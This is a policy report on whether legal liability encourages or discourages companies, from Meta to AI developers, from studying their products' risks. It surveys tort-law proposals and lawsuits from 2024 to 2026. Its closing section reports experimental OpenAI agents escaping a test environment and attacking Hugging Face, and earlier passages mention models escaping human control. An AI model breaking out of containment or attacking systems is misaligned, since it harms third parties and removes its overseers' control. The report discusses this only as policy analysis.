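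The privacy group EPIC notes that the settlement does not directly affect the lawsuits that individuals and school districts have brought against Meta. EPIC also reports that a related New Mexico case ended earlier in August with a judgment of nearly $1 billion against the company.

The settlement could also change who does the research. Meta says it will establish an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. The foundation could run studies that Meta's lawyers would have discouraged, although users who consent may differ from those who do not. As in Dana's model, outside research could also give Meta more reason to do its own.

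### Harm that companies measured but did not report

The documents that plaintiffs obtained contain a good deal of Meta's research from recent years, which suggests that liability did not stop the company from investigating. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, compared documents from the US lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess each year how they may harm minors and users' well-being, among other risks, and to take effective steps in response.

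*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that Meta and TikTok tracked risks to minors closely but left most of the figures out of their European reports. Internal studies suggest that each company had classed millions of American minors as using its product in a harmful or problematic way. Many of the safety tools described in the reports were each used by fewer than 2 per cent of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not turn on optional reminders to take a break. TikTok's leaders had initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5 per cent.

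In 2023, well after the clampdown that followed Haugen's leak, Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22 per cent of these recommendations led to a request to follow, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*. Such a finding could be very damaging in court, yet Meta investigated the problem and recorded the result. Stone had said that the full record would show more than a decade of research into the issues that mattered most to parents. The evidence from Meta's opponents supports him on the narrow point that the company kept doing research.

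The comparison is much less informative about whether Meta reduced its research. Lawyers selected many of these documents to help win a case, so the documents are not a representative sample of the company's work and do not show how the number of studies changed from year to year.

Liability may also deter some kinds of research more than others. A company needs to know how many teenagers use a feature in order to run the product, and its systems collect much of this information automatically. A study of whether Instagram causes depression has less commercial use, and it could supply the proof of causation that individual plaintiffs would otherwise struggle to find. Meta may therefore have continued to count bad experiences while avoiding studies of their effects on health. The advice to block or redesign research on mental health harms is consistent with this.

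The EU's Digital Services Act was meant to make companies' findings about the risks of their own products public. Chapman and Steinberg found that the reports from its first two years mostly described policies and safety features and gave no measure of how well they worked. American plaintiffs would also have access to any figure published in Europe. That gave the companies a reason to leave such figures out, but it does not show that they did so for that reason. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law over addictive design, including in how it assessed the risk.

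### Other platforms

The evidence about other social media companies mostly concerns disclosure. *Measuring Risk II*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's second comparison, covers Snap and YouTube and concludes that they have the tools to assess risk but lack motivation and transparency. It does not establish that either company cut back its research. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snap were generally less detailed than those against Meta, so a similar cutback at one of those three companies could have left less public evidence.

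Twitter, now called X, clearly retreated from investigating its own risks. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed most of a team that studied whether its algorithms were biased or harmful. A year earlier, Twitter had published research showing that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it examined. But the company dismissed the team while laying off about half of its staff, and the new owner's priorities and the need to save money explain the decision better than any lawsuit does.

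### Leaks or lawsuits

Meta's first clampdown came more than four years before the large verdicts, so the verdicts cannot have caused it. The threat of lawsuits might have, since companies respond to legal risks long before a jury reaches a verdict.

| Restriction on research | What had happened shortly before | Lawsuits over harm to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta stops Project Mercury (2020) | Critical press coverage | The states had not yet begun their investigation |
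| Meta tightens control of researchers (from late 2021) | Haugen's leak | The states began investigating in 2021, and families were suing by January 2022 |
| Lawyers advise researchers to remove findings and block research (November 2022 to July 2023) | A federal court began handling the lawsuits together in October 2022 | Many were pending, and 29 states sued in 2023 |

The leak and the lawsuits were connected. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the states' case resulted from an investigation that followed newspaper reports in 2021, beginning with *The Wall Street Journal*'s. One reason to fear a leak is that it can show plaintiffs that they have a case. A manager who restricted research in late 2021 could therefore have been worried about the next news story, the next lawsuit or both.

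The type of restriction is further evidence of its purpose. Limiting the number of employees who can open a file makes a leak less likely but gives no protection in discovery, so the restrictions on discussion groups in October 2021 look like a response to leaks. Running a study through lawyers may keep it out of court but does not physically prevent an employee from copying it, so the advice in 2022 and 2023 looks like a response to legal risk, which is the reason the researchers gave in their messages.

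Cost-cutting and changed priorities may also have reduced Meta's research. The company laid off about 11,000 people in November 2022, the same month as the earliest of the four documents. Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on artificial intelligence, had laid off hundreds more people and was backing away from virtual reality. If Meta now studies children's safety in virtual reality less, the reason may just be that the division is shrinking. But a budget cut cannot explain why a lawyer would ask to have a finding removed after the company had already paid for it.

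Most likely, the leak and the bad press started Meta's retreat from research, and by late 2022 fear of liability was also shaping it. How much research Meta would have done without the lawsuits is unknown. Estimating this would require a yearly count of Meta's studies and a similar company that had a leak but faced no legal threat.

### Predictions after the verdicts

Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, told Vanian that Meta's damning internal findings seemed to contradict the way it portrayed itself in public. Meta could have addressed that criticism by publishing more. Vanian was more pessimistic, concluding that companies, including AI developers, must now ask whether it is in their interest to fund such research at all.

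Others expected the verdicts to make companies investigate their products more. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quoted a prediction that companies would reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understood them. Both predictions could come true at the same company, which could test its age checks and time limits more thoroughly because good results would help it in court, but still decide not to study whether its product makes teenagers depressed.

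## The argument over AI liability, 2024–2026

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but legal scholars kept arguing about whether liability makes AI developers more careful. People injured by an AI system can already sue its developer for negligence. The argument is mainly about whether to make those cases easier to win, and whether developers would then study their models' risks more or less.

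### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants strict liability for harm from the most advanced AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing such AI to keeping a tiger, whose owner has to pay if it bites a neighbour, however careful the owner was. An earlier post by Weil, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), identified two gaps in current tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. The law makes victims prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

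Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that a developer that has to pay for all the harm it does will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. These precautions include testing a model before release, having experts attack it to find weaknesses, and researching how it works. Customers harmed by a developer can punish it by switching to a competitor, but a bystander whose identity an AI agent steals cannot. Weil adds that regulators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write rules, whereas courts can wait until harm occurs and then make developers pay for it.

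This last argument assumes that developers estimate their own risks sensibly. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the developers most willing to release a powerful model may be those that most underestimate its dangers. The threat of a lawsuit does little to make a developer test for a risk it has already dismissed.

Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been safer. He expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they used established safety methods. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" on dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because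 a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

A plaintiff who complains of poor testing must also prove that the lack of testing caused the injury. If a chatbot's advice injures someone and the developer had skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this hard to prove. Geistfeld made a similar objection to the rule that treats manufacturers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would reveal. Strict liability would remove the need to prove what the missing test would have found.

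Ramakrishnan replies that courts are more flexible than Weil supposes. A court can find that releasing a product at all was negligent, as Pennsylvania's highest court recognised in a 2014 drug case. A developer that told a jury nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour would invite punitive damages. Courts also require less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred where a negligent act had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

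Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. The victim would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. The developer could still defend itself with test records showing that it had been careful, which it could not do under strict liability.

### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

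Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. For harm too large to compensate or insure, expanded punitive damages are meant to make a developer pay extra after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a flaw is 1,000 times as likely to cause a $10 million accident as a $1 trillion catastrophe. A court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to each smaller case to make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe.

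These damages would depend on the size of the risk, so they would not single out developers that knew about it. But plaintiffs would need to show how likely the catastrophe was, and the developer's own risk assessment could be the best evidence. The rule could therefore encourage a developer to build safer models but discourage it from writing down how dangerous it thinks they are.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities could create a similar problem. Weil disputes the claim that frontier AI (the most capable models) is very unlikely to qualify as abnormally dangerous. He thinks the main question is whether it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when the developer takes reasonable care. A developer's study showing that a danger remained despite every reasonable safeguard would help a plaintiff prove such a risk.

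In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability alone cannot supply safety research, which he calls a public good. A developer that pays for a discovery about AI safety cannot easily keep its competitors from benefiting. Wagner made the same point about manufacturers that test a chemical their competitors also sell. Strict liability could therefore give a developer a reason to test its own model but not to fund basic research that would help everyone.

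### Why AI developers might investigate less

Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in May 2024 that fear of liability could discourage AI companies from investigating or documenting risks. They suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate, treat investigation as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. They wrote that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if forced to choose.

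Ramakrishnan was more favorable to tort law that September, in the *Wall Street Journal* article "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that detailed regulation might be premature because AI safety was poorly understood and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging and considered relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse". He attributes the change to what AI models can now do, rather than to new evidence of how developers respond to lawsuits.

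In his 2026 article, he still prefers negligence to other forms of liability. But he expects any form to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as he thinks liability does with makers of dangerous products in general.

Ramakrishnan thinks the effect could be worse for AI because developers face less regulation. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also have reason to fear lawsuits, but regulators can demand information from them or order recalls. In practice, though, the EPA rarely obtained complete test data from chemical manufacturers. AI developers also have some duties already, under laws California and New York passed in 2025 that require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

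His other reason is that so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to a Stanford report that he cites. Many of the leading independent evaluation groups employ people who used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. The groups also depend on the developers for access to the models. If a developer decides not to study a danger, there may be nobody else who can.

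Outside research was more common for the chemicals Wagner compared, and universities and research institutes did most of the studies on people. Outsiders can test a chatbot once it is on sale, so Ramakrishnan's argument applies best to models that a company uses only internally, and to research that requires information about how the company trained them.

Some of the worst harms AI could cause, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, are also among the least understood. Ramakrishnan considers learning about these risks perhaps the most urgent task in governing frontier AI. If liability discouraged even a little of this research, it could do a lot of damage.

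Others expect careful records to help developers in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting risk management can make AI safer and save developers money. It says voluntary AI standards already have legal force because US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls if they use autonomous AI, since jurors may treat even its unexpected behaviour as foreseeable.

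This advice is about recording precautions, and a company could follow it without looking for new dangers. It could document every safeguard it installed and still decide not to study whether they fail.

### Why strict liability would be only a partial cure

Under strict liability, evidence that a developer knew of a risk should matter less. Van der Merwe and colleagues listed strict liability as a possible remedy for the chilling effect, but Ramakrishnan now thinks it would solve only part of the problem and could make another part worse.

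Evidence of what the developer knew could still lead to punitive damages, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a defendant behaved badly. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan thinks the remaining damages could be too low to make companies careful.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a compensation scheme that would remove much of this penalty on knowledge by making what a developer paid depend much less on whether it knew of the danger. It would work like workers' compensation, in which injured employees receive fixed benefits without proving fault. For some kinds of AI harm, victims would receive payments set by a schedule and could no longer bring state tort claims. But a study linking a developer's model to an injury could still help victims claim these payments.

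Strict liability could make causation even harder to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. The developer can log what customers do if it keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, but if it publishes them, a criminal can use the model without leaving such a record, and the victim may never prove which model was involved.

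Suppose the expected harm from misuse is $100 million if a developer keeps its model's weights on its own servers and $200 million if it publishes them. Victims could trace 80 per cent of the harm in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $80 million if it kept the weights and $20 million if it published them, so it would save money by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence, if courts considered keeping the weights reasonable and publishing them careless, it would pay nothing if it kept them and expect to pay $20 million if it published them.

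The same reasoning applies to research. If the developer studied whether criminals were using its published model, its findings could connect the model to attacks that victims could not otherwise trace. That connection would help plaintiffs more under strict liability, because they would not also have to prove negligence, while evidence that the developer knew of the danger would help them more under a negligence rule. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks each rule is worse than the other in one respect.

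Bankruptcy is another difficulty. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
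| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so it does best with the basic programme under strict liability. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. Negligence therefore improves the incentive in this example, but the developer would still not choose the comprehensive programme, even if that were the only way to avoid liability.

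Ramakrishnan expects this difference to affect arguments inside the company. Under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell executives that following best practice in testing offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer cannot make that argument. However, the breach investigators' interviews suggest that lawyers may also use their influence to keep findings out of writing.

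### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for developers that remain ignorant:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay more than the victim's losses if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
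- After certain catastrophes, directors and officers would be personally liable if the company had not hired such outsiders.
- The company could face penalties, and its directors and officers personal liability, if a catastrophe followed its failure to use a safety precaution that a comparable developer was using.

These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, and the last would give a developer a reason to study its competitors' methods. Personal liability could also influence executives who would lose little if the company went bankrupt. But a developer would face most of these penalties only after someone had traced an injury to its model and won a lawsuit, so the penalties would do little about the most obscure risks, as in Dana's example of the wrinkle cream.

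Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would be enough. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate their risks and to let government officials or independent firms check the work before anyone is hurt. A developer that skipped a required test could then face a penalty even if nobody could prove an injury.

*No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) proposes personal legal consequences for AI executives who "knowingly" put the public at risk. This would give executives a reason to act on risks they know about, but also a reason to avoid learning about them. Ramakrishnan's version avoids this problem by making executives liable for failing to commission independent investigations.

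### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Schwarcz and Wolff, two of the researchers who had studied how lawyers control breach investigations, argue that liability would work badly for AI because companies would insure against it. Their 2025 paper, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describes how a similar plan failed in cybersecurity. In 2012 the US government gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them.

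Insurers never learned enough to do this. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires that could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security brought little or no discount. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

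Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to have the same problems. These insurers have few past accidents to learn from, AI changes quickly, and few of them have the expertise to examine a model. One fault in a widely used model could also affect many policyholders at once. Insurers may therefore help developers avoid paying for harm without helping them prevent it. Perhaps they will bring in lawyers, as insurers did after data breaches, or require token safeguards.

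Schwarcz and Wolff's argument depends on developers buying insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear from public information how much liability insurance frontier developers had. A company that pays its own damages has a direct reason to prevent accidents, whatever insurers charge. The argument may therefore fit a small business using an AI agent better than a developer big enough to cover large losses itself.

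Others draw a more favorable lesson from cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers often require it, but say insurers struggle to check that companies use it properly. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that AI insurers could reward safer developers as early fire insurers rewarded safer buildings. All three work for or helped found a company that sells AI insurance services, so they have a financial interest in the argument.

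The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance creates a market incentive to measure risk more accurately but probably will not work without liability. A developer that does not expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

Schwarcz and Wolff would instead require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They praise California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, for requiring large developers to report risks and safeguards. The testing requirement matters because a duty to disclose known risks can weaken a company's incentive to look for more, as the economic models predict.

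### Sceptics of new liability

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, argued in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that courts and states lacked the expertise to set rules for a technology they did not yet understand. He also argued that differing state laws would force developers to spend more on lawyers, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. Frazier feared "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making their systems safer. On this view, liability could lead firms to keep more records without investigating risks more seriously.

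Weil replied that strict liability avoids much of this because it doesn't prescribe procedures for companies to follow. In every state that adopts the rule, the developer pays if its model causes harm. Weil also thinks disagreement about the risks makes liability more useful, because legislators don't have to agree on the right precautions in advance.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that lawsuits could end the long period in which American software companies largely escaped liability and innovated quickly. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because he thinks the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them instead of paying for precautions. If he is right, greater potential liability would do little to encourage or discourage research into catastrophic risks.

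Ball considers one compromise, a safe harbour for developers that follow industry best practices. This would reward them for running any tests those practices include. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it would also weaken developers' incentive to go beyond those practices, which could quickly become outdated.

Ball's more novel proposal is that developers and business customers divide responsibility by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. Developers would get protection from tort claims and publish basic safety information. The contracts could include payments to injured outsiders, but one reader replied that a bystander hurt by an AI system never agreed to any contract. Ball does not think contracts alone could handle catastrophes.

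Ball and Ramakrishnan disagreed about tort law, but they wrote together in 2025 that the main task of frontier AI regulation was arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks.

### The turn towards strict liability in 2026

Support for strict liability grew after AI agents broke into real computer systems. After an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that tort law already had a suitable rule for deciding who should pay. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as courts treat explosives, because it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can remove.

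That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposed a model bill. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

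Under the bill, victims would not have to prove a defect, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm. The bill would also apply strict liability to the disasters most likely to bankrupt a developer, where Ramakrishnan thinks the rule works worst. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. That would make publishing riskier for the developer but would not help victims trace an attack to its model.

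By October, strict liability was gaining a lot of support, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), though Kahn cautioned that it might not work and could discourage companies from releasing open models. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) again called for changes to the law. *AI companies must be held liable* (2026), an editorial in Michigan's Daily Press, called liability "a powerful incentive to behave responsibly". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI.

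The White House also ordered frontier companies to immediately disclose any known incidents involving rogue AI, Kahn reported. Such an order can expose hidden findings, but it does not require companies to look for new ones.

### What the proposals would reward

US proposals and recent laws would change different parts of a developer's decision about whether to investigate risks. Ramakrishnan and AI Frontiers describe most of the state and federal measures below.

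| Measure | What it does | Likely effect on investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict liability for catastrophes | Makes it more valuable to find preventable dangers, and riskier to create proof of causation |
| Rhode Island SB 358, proposed in 2025 | Makes a developer pay when its model wrongs an outsider and neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it | Similar, but also covers smaller harms |
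| Federal AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025 | Lets people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability | Gives developers more reason to look for defects, but both sides could use the results |
| Michigan SB 760, proposed in 2025 | Lets minors sue over harm from companion chatbots, including for punitive damages | Encourages testing for harm to children, but could penalise a company that knew of a danger and did not act |
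| California SB 813, proposed in 2025 | Protects developers that meet outside safety standards | Rewards the tests in the standards, with little reward for others |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law | Require safety frameworks and incident reports | Create duties that apply before anyone sues, but reporting alone does not ensure a thorough search |
| Compulsory tests or audits, as Ramakrishnan and Schwarcz and Wolff recommend | Require investigation before harm occurs | Makes skipping a required test costly even if nobody can trace an injury |

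California has also barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The law removes that defense but does not change the value of test results as evidence.

None of the measures that only add liability would stop plaintiffs from using a developer's research against it. The safe harbour in SB 813 would give some protection to developers that met the standards, but it would not protect research as such. A developer that made an alarming discovery outside the required tests could still worry about creating evidence. Compulsory testing would address that worry only for the tests that regulators thought to require.

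### What each side expects developers to do

If Weil is right, developers facing stricter liability will spend more on testing and safety research, especially to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. If Ramakrishnan is right, they will keep running tests that help show they were careful, but avoid or restrict studies that could prove causation or reveal a danger they do not want to fix. The total number of safety tests could therefore rise even if Ramakrishnan is right.

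Schwarcz and Wolff predict more legal supervision and token safeguards, but little improvement in the systems themselves. Frazier expects more paperwork and legal costs. Ball's view implies that developers will do little about catastrophic risks unless something other than liability makes them.

Researchers could check the facts behind several of these disagreements. They could see whether insurers offer lower premiums to developers with better test results, and whether developers respond to those premiums. Ramakrishnan expects courts to treat the release of an unpredictable model as negligent and to relax the proof of causation, while Weil expects them to ask only about standard precautions. It will become clearer which approach courts take as more cases reach judgment. Researchers could also compare how developers treat tests of their safeguards with how they treat studies of whether their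 products injure people.

Neither Ramakrishnan nor Weil measures how liability has changed how much testing AI developers do. Ramakrishnan relies mainly on economic reasoning and the history of toxic products, and Weil on the principle that companies take more care when they pay for the harm they cause. Schwarcz and Wolff have direct evidence about insurers and lawyers, but it comes from cybersecurity.

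Even with better evidence, Weil and Ball would disagree about how much innovation is worth giving up to prevent harm. Strict liability might also be fair to someone injured by an AI system even if it led developers to do less research. Legislators would then still have to weigh compensating that person against research that might protect others.

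## What AI developers have done under legal threat, 2024–2026

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself following a months-long relationship with one of the company's chatbots. Lawsuits against AI developers multiplied over the next two years, and by November 2026 ten US states and dozens of private plaintiffs were suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. If fear of liability leads developers to study risks less, there should be some sign of it in this period.

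| Date | Legal exposure | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI admits that some of its safeguards have failed |
| October 2025 | Several investigations and the Raine case continue | OpenAI publishes figures on users in mental distress |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Seven more suits against OpenAI; Character.AI settles with Garcia | OpenAI defends its safety testing in court |
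| June to July 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; several other states demand information | OpenAI's agents attack another company during testing |
| September to October 2026 | California investigates OpenAI; eight more states sue it | OpenAI shelves a model; OpenAI and Anthropic publish cases of misbehaving agents |
| November 2026 | Advocacy groups sue five developers; California sues OpenAI | OpenAI says that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases |

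The early cases concerned vulnerable users of chatbots. The judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Other developers could therefore expect similar suits to proceed. Character.AI, Google and others later agreed to settle with Garcia on undisclosed terms, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Seven suits followed Raine in November 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*.

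The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that the company said its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these claims to the states' case against Meta.

### What OpenAI measured after the Raine suit

On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued it, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

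OpenAI cautions that such rare events are hard to count. If 100 of every 100,000 users were planning suicide, and OpenAI's software flagged all of them plus 50 others by mistake, the reported rate would be 0.15 per cent and a third of the flags would be wrong. The company also had clinicians review more than 1,800 of its models' responses, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

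Some of the results could help plaintiffs. In an automated test using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the previous version of the GPT-5 model responded as OpenAI wanted 77 per cent of the time, and the new version 91 per cent. A lawyer for someone who had used the older version could tell a jury that it failed in almost a quarter of these conversations. OpenAI published the figures anyway and said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

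This is good evidence against a general chilling effect, because OpenAI investigated a risk, recorded what it found and disclosed the results while a family was suing it over that risk. It is weaker evidence that the lawsuit caused the research. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) notes that when the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued, it said it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. Garcia had sued ten months before the launch, so OpenAI may have feared a similar claim, but it may also have been responding to public concern or its own data.

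The October figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse, which is the most important question in many injury cases. They measure how many users were in distress and how well ChatGPT replied, but some of these users would have been suicidal without it.

OpenAI had come closer to studying this before Raine. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with almost 1,000 participants, in which heavier users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Randomly varying access to ChatGPT would provide better evidence about harm, but the evidence from Meta suggested that liability may deter this kind of study most.

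### Product changes after lawsuits

Developers also changed their products after people sued. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI and OpenAI both introduced parental controls and that OpenAI assembled a panel of health experts. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in an interview that he was encouraged by OpenAI's actions since the Raine suit (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, Insurance Journal, 2025). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026.

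These changes suggest that lawsuits encourage precautions, but a company can take precautions without investigating anything. It can add parental controls without studying how often its chatbot harms teenagers or how many parents turn the controls on. Meta, for example, offered many safety tools that hardly any minors used.

Other improvements did require research. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its software sometimes failed to block harmful content because it underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards in long conversations and researching how ChatGPT could respond properly if a user mentioned suicide in one chat and later started another. By late October it had built a harder test of long conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on it.

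### How plaintiffs use testing and knowledge

The lawsuits give developers reasons both to test and to avoid testing. Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis, accuses OpenAI of deliberately cutting safety testing short. His complaint (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025) also alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. More testing would have helped OpenAI answer the first allegation, but the results could have supported the second.

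1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI's defence in Raine relies on its mental health testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. This defence shows other developers that a good test record is worth having, but it gives them less reason to run a test that they expect their model to fail.

Plaintiffs have also used what OpenAI learned about its product against the company. Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). Without that monitoring, they would have had weaker evidence that the company had received warnings about their son.

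OpenAI's public statements can also be used against it in court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's admission that GPT-4o had leaned towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. The complaint uses this admission and safety researchers' warnings to argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous.

These filings show why a developer's lawyer might want less research or fewer written findings. They don't show that any lawyer obtained either.

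### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the incident was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's lawsuit includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

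These claims concern harm from the testing itself. They are more like an injury claim from a drug trial than a claim that uses a study to prove what a company knew. A developer could respond by containing its tests better or by running fewer tests of dangerous abilities.

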